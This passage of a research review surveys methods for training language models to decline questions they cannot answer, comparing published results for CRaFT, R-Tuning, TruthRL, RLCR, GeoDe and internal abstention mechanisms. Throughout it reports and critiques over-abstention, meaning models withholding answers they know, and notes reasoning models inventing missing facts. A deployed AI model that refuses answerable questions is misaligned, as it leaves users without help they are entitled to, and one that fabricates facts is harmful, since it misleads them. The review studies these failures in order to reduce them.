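The second kind of conflict is more common on some benchmarks than on others. After rehearsal, the model improved on up to 69% of the MMLU questions it had previously had a less than 50% chance of answering correctly, compared with 12% to 23% of such questions on TriviaQA.

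CRaFT is meant to reduce over-abstention, but the resulting models mostly give fewer right answers than standard relabelling does. This happened in seven of the eight comparisons, which cover two Llama models and four tests. The results for Llama 3 8B on questions like those in its training data were:

| Training | MMLU: right | wrong | declined | TriviaQA: right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
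| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Standard relabelling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

Zhu and colleagues report an improvement because they judge models by a combined score of their own. It works out as

share right − share wrong × (original share right ÷ original share wrong)

If the original model answers everything, this scoring rule sets the confidence threshold for answering at the original model's accuracy. On MMLU, a wrong answer loses about two points and the threshold is 67%, so a model scores higher on average by declining a question it has a 60% chance of getting right. Many users would consider that over-abstention.

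CRaFT made the model more cautious and also improved its choice of which questions to decline. On MMLU, it declined many more questions than standard relabelling did. If those extra abstentions had been random, the same loss of right answers would have left 18% of the answers wrong instead of 9.6%. The caution may be partly due to the training mix, which had four "I don't know" examples for every answer, although standard relabelling used the same mix. A version that selected by certainty alone, without rehearsal, came closer to the stated aim. It raised Llama 2 7B's right answers on TriviaQA from 41.3% to 45.2% and its wrong answers from 18.3% to 20.5%.

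*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also tries to fix the labels by basing them on the model's internal beliefs instead of on whether its sampled answers were right.

### Effects on other abilities and on users

Losses on factual questions don't show whether a model gets worse at reasoning or everyday requests. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* after changing 2.5% of the training data. They took 64,000 examples of general instruction-following, estimated which ones most affected abstention, and replaced the responses to 1,600 of them with statements such as "I cannot provide a useful response".

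OLMo2 7B went from declining 46.9% of unanswerable questions to declining 63.3%, but the share of its abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. Together with the model's overall accuracy, these figures imply that needless abstentions roughly doubled, from about 11% to 24% of answerable questions. Luo and colleagues call this a minor penalty, but a user whose questions mostly have answers would notice it.

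The study measured general ability only for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo2. The model's scores on tests of common sense and school science changed by about one point or less. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 38.7% to 36.2%. Replacing randomly chosen responses with statements of willingness to help lowered accuracy almost as much, to 36.3%, so teaching abstention wasn't the cause. The result is reassuring about small amounts of abstention data, but it comes from one very small model, and multiple-choice tests and mathematics problems don't measure how well a model follows instructions.

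The order of training may matter more. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combined CRaFT with training to refuse unsafe requests. Safety training followed by abstention training substantially reduced both general ability and factual accuracy. With the order reversed, the models kept both and still learned to decline unsafe requests and questions they couldn't answer. A finished assistant has usually had safety training already, so developers who add abstention training to it would be using the harmful order.

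The closest evidence on user preference comes from long answers, compared by a judge model instead of users. When factuality training also rewarded helpfulness or relevance, the judge rated the new answers about as good as the old ones, or slightly better. When it didn't, the judge preferred the new answers only about 40% of the time. These models were still answering, however, and readers may react quite differently to a bare "I don't know".

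Widely used models can also be very reluctant to answer. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, each declined about half the questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026). *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model which abstains should also tell the user where to find reliable information. Abstain-R1's training similarly rewards the model for explaining what is missing. Both approaches give the user a next step, although the answer is still withheld.

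## Do the gains hold on questions unlike the training data?

Abstention training carries over well to other collections of factual questions. After Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a three-way reward on one collection, its wrong answers fell by 63% on that collection and by an average of 61% on three others. The calibration of stated confidence carries over less well. A model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on other tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers, if applied later, can almost eliminate abstention.

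Suppose a developer trains a model to decline trivia questions it can't answer. What the model meets afterwards can differ from its training in four ways:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The dataset | Trivia questions from another collection |
| The subject | School mathematics or medicine |
| The reason for abstaining | A false premise, a missing fact, or an answer that changed after training |
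| The model itself | The developer trains it further for another purpose |

A model that has learned to detect when its recall is weak should also handle trivia questions from another dataset. That signal helps little when a question omits a necessary fact, because the model's recall of the subject may be strong.

### Other collections of factual questions

Wei and colleagues trained their TruthRL models on CRAG alone, so Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue were all new to them. Without retrieved documents, Llama's results were:

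| Test | Before: right | wrong | After: right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (training set) | 40.1% | 44.5% | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9% | 49.2% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0% | 53.9% | 33.2% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% | 64.7% | 8.2% | 16.0% | 75.8% |

The loss of right answers was small on every dataset. Transfer was weakest on Natural Questions, where wrong answers fell by only 37%. The trained model declined to answer 45% of the questions it didn't get right on Natural Questions, compared with 73% on CRAG.

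With retrieved documents, Llama's right answers rose by 8.8 points on Natural Questions and 7.7 on HotpotQA, compared with 7.8 on CRAG, so whatever the model learned about using documents also transferred. Qwen2.5 7B had larger drops in wrong answers, ranging from 58% on Natural Questions to 93% on MuSiQue, but it also lost more than half of its right answers on MuSiQue.

The gains from supervised training transferred, but with a greater loss of right answers. In the same experiments, R-Tuning lowered Llama's wrong answers on the three new sets from an average of 56% to 31%, and its right answers from 29% to 18%. An and Xu saw a similar loss when they trained on ParaRel and tested on TriviaQA.

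Training on several datasets at once might help abstention carry over to new kinds of questions. Zhang and colleagues mixed ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA and two sets of claims to check against evidence, and trained models to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to each answer. They tested the models on HaluEval questions, which weren't in the mixture. The 13B model's average precision, their measure of ranking, was 80.4%, compared with 75.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture. The two smaller models gained one to two points.

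This test only weakly supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that declining unknown questions is a general skill that training on several tasks strengthens. HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, one of the five training sets, so they differ only mildly from the training data. Both models compared were trained on all five sets, so the result doesn't show whether training on several tasks helped.

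### New subjects

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with single datasets are a harder test. They divided ParaRel into 31 domains, trained on questions from 15 of them, and kept the other 16 for testing. They split the subjects of MMLU in the same way. The table shows the 13B model that learned to replace unknown answers with "I don't know" phrases. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the over-abstention rate:

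| Test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Known questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, training domains | 38% | 6% | 56% | 17% |
| ParaRel, new domains | 23% | 7% | 70% | 40% |
| MMLU, training subjects | 24% | 18% | 57% | 43% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 33% | 16% | 52% | 37% |

On ParaRel, wrong answers stayed rare in the new domains, but the model withheld more than twice the share of answers it knew than it did in the training domains. On MMLU, switching to new subjects did no visible harm, which may be because all the subjects use the same four-option format.

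Despite so much over-abstention, abstention training removed more wrong answers for each right answer lost in ParaRel's new domains than in the training domains. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it cut wrong answers by 51 points and right answers by 19 in the new domains, against 28 points each in the training domains. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model facts or formats that help in the training domains, but most of that benefit disappears elsewhere.

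Smaller models transferred worse. In the new ParaRel domains, the 13B model was right on 76% of the questions it answered, down from 87% in the training domains. For the 3B model, the figure fell from 83% to 44%, so a reader could no longer rely much on it to answer only the questions it would get right.

Mathematics is further from trivia. Wei and colleagues gave GSM8K's school mathematics problems to models trained on CRAG's factual questions:

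| Training on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning's extreme abstention on school mathematics is at least partly due to lost ability. The original model solved 83% of the problems, but ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG's reference answers reduced that to 16%. Both kinds of supervised training probably taught the model to give a short answer without working through the problem. A model that can no longer solve these problems is right to decline them, so R-Tuning's abstentions should not all be counted as over-abstention.

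TruthRL did no such damage to mathematics, and Wei and colleagues describe the result as strong generalization. But the model rarely abstained, declining about a sixth of the problems it failed to solve, compared with nearly three quarters of such questions on CRAG. So although the result is good evidence that the training did not harm the model's mathematics, it is weak evidence that the tendency to abstain carried over.

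Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by not training at all. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) note that most of the stronger abstention methods need labeled questions for training or tuning, and warn that this may harm performance in other domains. Their alternative uses no labeled questions and instead has several language models examine an answer, either cooperating or challenging it. It beat 11 existing methods in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task. This fits their warning, although having extra models check an answer could help for other reasons.

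### Confidence on new subjects

Early experiments on stated confidence gave mixed results. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, and it was less well calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there. Kapoor and colleagues reported good generalization for their correctness classifiers, which had the advantage of training on questions from 16 benchmarks.

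Damani and colleagues ran a broader test of RLCR, which rewards a model for both right answers and accurate confidence. They took the Qwen2.5 7B models trained on HotpotQA and tested them on six other datasets:

| Test | Accuracy with RLCR | ECE: no training | ECE: correctness only | ECE: RLCR | AUROC: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
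| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Average | 56% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's average error is less than half that of correctness-only training, but it is still large, at about 20 percentage points. RLCR is also slightly more accurate, at 56.2% compared with 53.9%.

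RLCR also made calibration worse on CommonsenseQA, where almost every answer is right. The correctness-trained model states 85% to 100% confidence whatever the question, which Damani and colleagues note happens to suit an easy test. The RLCR model got 91% of its answers right but had a calibration error of 0.30, so it must have understated its confidence, which probably averaged around 60%. By the same reasoning, its confidence probably averaged around 46% on SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time. Its average confidence therefore differed by only about 15 points between the two tests, although its accuracy differed by almost 80.

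A model that stated the same moderate confidence in every answer would get almost all of RLCR's improvement in ECE over correctness-only training, and most of its improvement in Brier score. With the RLCR model's accuracy and 56% confidence in every answer on all six tests, its average ECE would be 0.23 and its average Brier score 0.25. RLCR reached 0.21 on both.

AUROC is better evidence of transfer, because a model that always gave the same confidence would score 0.50. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tests, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well on the other tests. The AUROC of the separate judge model that Damani and colleagues trained to grade answers fell from 0.66 to 0.58. RLCR gave similar results with two other models. Outside HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.65 with OLMo-2 7B and 0.71 with Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.53 and 0.62 after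 correctness-only training.

Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons why RLCR might transfer better than a separate judge. The model writes about its doubts before stating a confidence, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve during training, and it can use the same internal information to answer and to judge its confidence. They tested only the first of these reasons. When the RLCR model skipped writing about its doubts, its average error on the six tests rose from 0.21 to 0.26, so the written doubts account for a small part of the benefit.

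The model's confidence figures were also less consistent on unfamiliar questions. Its confidences in competing answers to the same question added up to about 100% on HotpotQA, but often to more than that on other tests.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. On five tests outside mathematics, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for correctness-only training. A version of RLCR that began with 500 supervised examples had a lower ECE, 0.18, but its accuracy was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues first suspected that the supervised stage had caused the model to lose knowledge from earlier training.

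The researchers then read the model's responses and found that it often worked out the right answer but wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. When they added an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there, accuracy rose to 49.8%, with an ECE of 0.21. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge came from a habit the model learned in mathematics training, where answers are usually numbers.

Wu and colleagues tested a larger jump, from competition mathematics to SimpleQA's obscure facts. Their Qwen3 4B model knew very few of these facts and answered about 6% of the questions correctly both before and after training:

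| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE (smoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no training | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Trained to state confidence | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Critic's estimate | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The rise in AUROC reflects transfer, since training on mathematics problems taught the model nothing about these facts. But the model's confidence remained far too high. With an error of 0.46 and almost no right answers, it must have stated about 50% confidence on average. If a user hid every answer with confidence below 50%, they would still see wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions.

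The model's calibration error matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's but is well above Grok 4's, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both. Those two models are from 2025 and much larger. The critic network, which had the lowest error on difficult mathematics, still ranked answers well on SimpleQA, but its confidence was less well calibrated than that of the model trained to state its own confidence.

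How a model ranks its answers by confidence transfers to new subjects better than its overall confidence level does, so a developer could correct the level using a small set of graded answers from each new subject. This requires knowing in advance which subjects users will ask about.

### Other reasons to abstain

So far the model has had to recognize gaps in its own knowledge. Other questions call for abstention however much it knows. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gathered more than 35,000 of these from 20 datasets and grouped them into six scenarios:

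| Scenario | Why a definite answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The background information lacks a necessary fact |
| Underspecified intent | It isn't clear what the user is asking |

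For example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for her dog and asks how much to give. The model can't answer without the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, which includes asking for the weight or pointing out that it is missing. A language model classifies the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

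One study tested 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Most were ordinary assistants without a dedicated stage of abstention training, so the results don't measure how well such training transfers. But they do show that a model's skill at one kind of abstention is a poor guide to its skill at another. Models declined nearly all the questions in a set with no known answers and almost none in a set of medical cases with missing details. No model was best on every set, and Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average score.

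More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They abstained more often when they should have on mathematics problems with missing facts, but they abstained less on questions about recent events.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether R-Tuning, which trains a model on gaps in its knowledge, also teaches it to spot faulty questions. They used three sets of questions without answers. The first set contradicts common sense, such as asking why mice can catch cats. The second asks about invented things, such as the lifespan of an animal that doesn't exist. The third, from a benchmark called SelfAware, contains questions that nobody can answer. The 13B model trained to say "I am unsure" declined 96% to 98% of them, while the untrained model declined 5% to 28%, even though its prompt allowed it to refuse.

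Zhang and colleagues measured those rates only on unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. The rates would be impressive if the model had also answered similar questions that do have answers. Refusing answerable questions is a serious concern for R-Tuning, whose replacement variant declined more than half of the ordinary questions in most of its tests.

Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test is more informative because it contains both answerable and unanswerable questions. Abstain-R1 told them apart better than the original model did, although it had learned to spot missing information mainly from mathematics problems.

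### Training that comes afterwards

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught. Kirichenko and colleagues examined this with Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. They started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and applied supervised fine-tuning, then preference training with DPO, then reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

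Supervised and preference training made the model abstain more often in most scenarios where it should. The exception was underspecified context, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such examples. Abstention then declined after reinforcement learning. The 70-billion-parameter series followed the same pattern.

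Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek's 70B version of Llama 3.3 and s1.1 (a version of Qwen2.5 32B), with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy most. To test this, the researchers removed the background from problems, leaving only the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and then solved the invented problem.

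Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. Its written reasoning contained doubts, but it still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers favors definite responses. However, both reasoning models learned by imitating solutions written by other models, so rewards could have affected them only through those examples. The Tülu series provides more direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

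Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, isolated the effect of rewarding only correct answers. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems, each followed by an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. All the problems had answers, so this reply never earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined none or almost none after training.

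These were ordinary models that abstained little to begin with. To test directly whether abstention training lasts, researchers could train a model to decline questions it can't answer, continue with reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness, and then measure abstention again. Shi and colleagues' results give reason to expect a large drop, though a model that starts with a stronger habit of abstaining might keep more of it.

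Their remedy is to include unanswerable problems in the reinforcement learning itself. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems by removing a key fact, making a condition vague or adding a contradiction. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% of its rewrites truly unanswerable. Declining one of these problems earned a point, as did solving an ordinary problem, and every other response earned nothing. The table compares correctness-only training with the same training after they replaced 10% of the problems:

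| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | SelfAware questions declined | Average accuracy, five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

The three larger models had seldom declined such questions even before correctness-only training, so the remedy did much more than restore what that training had removed. The loss of two to four points in accuracy is small compared with that gain. The smallest model learned almost nothing at this ratio and needed 30% unanswerable problems.

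Shi and colleagues conclude from the SelfAware results that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, even outside mathematics. But they didn't test the models on any answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that isn't mathematics would get the same scores. Testing the models on SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions could have shown which explanation was right.

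The share of unanswerable problems needs care because it changes what the reward favors. Suppose a problem has probability u of being unanswerable, and the model has probability p of solving it if it is answerable. Answering earns an expected (1 − u)p points and declining earns u, so declining pays whenever

p < u ÷ (1 − u)

A model that can't tell which problems are unanswerable knows only how common they are. If 10% of problems are unanswerable, it does best to decline those it has less than an 11% chance of solving, which loses few right answers. The cut-off rises to 43% when 30% are unanswerable and to 100% when half are, where it does best to decline everything. A model that can recognize unanswerable problems has less reason to decline the others.

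The experiments broadly agree with this. With 1% unanswerable problems, abstention hardly changed. With 50%, Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer about 95% of the unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on the answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama's fell from about 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% at every ratio, which suggests it was better at distinguishing the two kinds of problem.

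## Does training teach a model what it knows, or only a habit of declining?

Training probably does some of both. Language models have internal signals of what they recognize even before abstention training, and the training seems to use them. But these signals track familiarity and the kind of question more closely than whether the model knows the particular answer. Training also changes how readily a model declines in general, and most studies can't separate that change from better judgment.

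### What each explanation predicts

On one account, training connects the words "I don't know" to an internal signal that the model lacks the answer. On the other, the model learns a habit of declining when the wording, topic or format resembles the "I don't know" examples, or simply of declining more often. The two accounts predict different results:

| Test | Training uses a signal of knowledge | Training creates a habit |
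|---|---|---|
| Which questions does the model decline? | Those it would have got wrong | Those that resemble the "I don't know" examples |
| What happens in a new subject? | It still declines what it would get wrong | It declines far too much or too little |
| What if the prompt has a new format? | It declines mostly the same questions | It declines different ones |
| What if the "I don't know" labels are random? | It can't learn which questions to decline | It learns much the same behavior |

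A model could pass the test in the first row by habit alone. If most of the training questions about obscure films had "I don't know" as their target, a model that declined every question about obscure films would mostly decline questions it would have missed. TruthRL's tendency to decline the hardest questions is therefore consistent with either knowledge or habit. Results in new subjects are mixed. TruthRL's gains carried over to other factual questions, but models trained with R-Tuning withheld far more known answers in new domains.

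A better test compares "I don't know" answers attached to unfamiliar questions with the same answers placed at random. Kang and colleagues found that only the first arrangement taught a model to decline unfamiliar questions more often. This counts against the claim in *KARL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for abstention, that supervised methods rely on memorizing refusal patterns instead of learning a flexible boundary. The result doesn't show whether the model declines because it lacks the answer or only because the subject is unfamiliar.

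### A signal that predates fine-tuning

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each active in certain contexts. One feature was active for names the model knew, such as Michael Jordan, and another for names it didn't, such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

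The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues then altered them in the chat version while it read 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every question. Removing that feature from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist, although it reduced abstention only slightly overall. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to decline using a distinction it had already learned in pretraining.

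In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when the text is formatted as a conversation with an assistant. Familiar names activate other features, which suppress this group and let the model answer.

For example, Claude declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because the name did not suppress its default of declining. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport. It also made up an answer, pickleball, when they gave it the start of a sentence about Batkin as plain text instead of a question in a conversation. This mechanism partly fits both explanations, since the conversation format triggers a general readiness to decline and recognition of the name removes it.

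A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. When asked to name a paper by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the features for known names and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. Claude declined without intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. A model that relies on name recognition to decide whether to answer will tend to fabricate obscure facts about famous people.

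Anthropic's account is based on a few prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features also did not make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism.

### Turning abstention up inside the model

Even if models have these signals, they still answer questions they should decline. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined what determines whether ten instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, answer or decline. Some of the test questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, and others because the passage provided didn't contain it.

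Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues calculated

margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an abstention

where "Unfortunately" and "Unclear" are examples of tokens that start an abstention. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

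The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each candidate and trained the gates to increase the difference in margin between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then added pressure to close every gate in one run and to open every gate in another. They classed a component as promoting answers if its gate stayed open in the first run, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed in the second. In a typical model, about 5% of all components belonged to one of these classes.

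Next they multiplied the output of these components by three. The abstention rates below follow from the error rates they report, averaged over the ten models:

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 32.0% | 38.4 points |
| Those promoting abstention | 80.3% | 41.5% | 38.8 points |
| Those promoting answers | 58.2% | 21.0% | 37.2 points |

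Amplifying the abstention components cut false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstentions rose by almost as much. The models became more cautious without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Training could reduce false answers in the same way, so a drop in them isn't, on its own, evidence that a model has learned what it knows.

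Amplification stops working when it is much stronger. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the abstention components by 1,000, eight of the ten models returned to within about two points of their original false-answer rate. The test used only unanswerable questions that the models had originally wrongly answered, so the rate could not rise above its starting value, and these eight models were again answering nearly all of the questions. The two Gemma models stayed below their starting rates.

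The limit comes from the way these models rescale their internal state between layers. At extreme settings, one component's output is far larger than everything else in that state, so after rescaling, multiplying it by 1,000 has nearly the same effect as multiplying it by 100. Amplifying the answer components this strongly almost eliminated needless abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention components act as a late correction, too weak to guarantee abstention. They may be right, but results at these settings are weak evidence about how the model normally works, because it has lost most of its information about the question.

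The models contained better information about when to answer than they used. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide whether to answer based on the contributions of the selected components. It made the right decision for 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the models, and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier of the same size that used other components did no better than the models, at 69.4%. On two datasets not used to train the classifier, the average gain was 6.9 points, so part of what it learned was specific to the training questions.

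This shows that a signal exists that abstention training could teach a model to use, but not that the training does so. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare any model before and after such training, and their questions were unanswerable regardless of what the model had memorized, because they either had no answer or lacked the necessary evidence.

### Training only on clear cases

The method in *Purging the Gray Zone*, called GeoDe, uses an internal signal to choose the training examples. Its developers first ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and grade the answers. They then train a probe on the model's internal state to predict whether the answer will be right. One version reads the state at the end of the question and the other at the end of the answer. The probe draws a boundary between the two outcomes, and the distance of a question from that boundary is

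d = (w · x + b) ÷ ‖w‖

where x is the list of numbers that describes the internal state, and w and b are what the probe has learned. A large positive value means that the probe confidently expects a right answer, and a large negative value means that it confidently expects a wrong one.

The two kinds of question overlap near the boundary, in a region the developers call the gray zone. In the tenth of the data closest to the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6. GeoDe therefore discards the three quarters of the remaining training questions closest to the boundary. For the rest, it keeps the right answer where d is positive and substitutes "I don't know" where d is negative, then applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

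The table uses the reliability score described earlier, on which 100 is perfect, and the GeoDe version that reads the question. The column for random abstention is a calculation of what the original model would score if it declined half of the questions by chance:

| Model and test | Random abstention | Prompt only | R-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3 8B** | | | | |
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 47 | 48.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 |
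| Natural Questions | 49 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| SciQ | 44 | 10.4 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| SimpleQA | 20 | 23.8 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | | | | |
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 50 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 47 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ | 38 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 17 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

GeoDe beat R-Tuning in every comparison, including those on unfamiliar datasets, and both scored well above random abstention on TriviaQA. A habit of declining a fixed share of questions can't explain these results. But for Qwen, GeoDe's advantage over the prompt was 14 points on TriviaQA and only about two on each of the other tests. If training had taught the model to use a general signal of its own knowledge, much more of that advantage should have carried over.

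The choice of training examples mattered less than the idea of a gray zone suggests. When the developers trained Qwen only on the quarter of questions closest to the boundary, which the probe could barely sort, it still scored 73.2 on TriviaQA, 10 points higher than with the prompt. It scored 76.2 with a simpler filter that didn't use the model's internal state and kept questions only if all ten sampled answers were right or all ten were wrong. Fine-tuning may not need very clean examples, possibly because it mostly draws out an existing ability to choose when to answer.

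The developers also varied the mix of answers and "I don't know" examples in the training targets while keeping the total at 20,000. With more answers in the mix, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The mix thus sets how cautious the models are in general, as the habit explanation predicts.

The internal signal can also be misleading. When Qwen was asked who Anakin Skywalker was, the probe estimated a 98% chance of a right answer. The estimate was 59% when Qwen was also given two passages, one containing the answer (Darth Vader) and one about an actor who had played the character, and Qwen gave the actor's name. In another case, an irrelevant passage raised the estimate from 46% to 72%, and Qwen again answered wrongly.

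### Tracing abstention to training examples

Luo and colleagues tried to find the training examples responsible for abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They estimated the effect of each of 64,000 general instruction-following examples on the probability that the model abstains in 300 cases where it should. The estimate compares the direction in which an example pushes the model's weights with the direction that makes those abstentions more likely, correcting for how sensitive the training objective is to each change in the weights.

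In one example predicted to strengthen abstention, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is a refusal. In another, predicted to weaken abstention, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response is a confident comparison.

Luo and colleagues took 1,600 examples from each end of the ranking and retrained four models with those examples deleted, counted twice or rewritten. They did the same with random sets of 1,600. Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what the estimates predicted. Many other examples may teach the same behavior, or the estimates, which describe very small changes in an example's weight, may not hold for large ones. The experiment provides no evidence that abstention depends on a small set of examples.

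Rewriting the responses as abstentions worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model then declined:

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to strengthen abstention rewritten | Examples predicted to weaken it rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
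| OLMo2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The selected examples had a larger effect than random ones in all four models. If training taught only a general readiness to decline, it shouldn't matter much which questions received the new responses. The gains were also largest for questions with no known answer or a false premise, the two kinds that Luo and colleagues had used to rank the examples, and much smaller for questions that left out necessary background.

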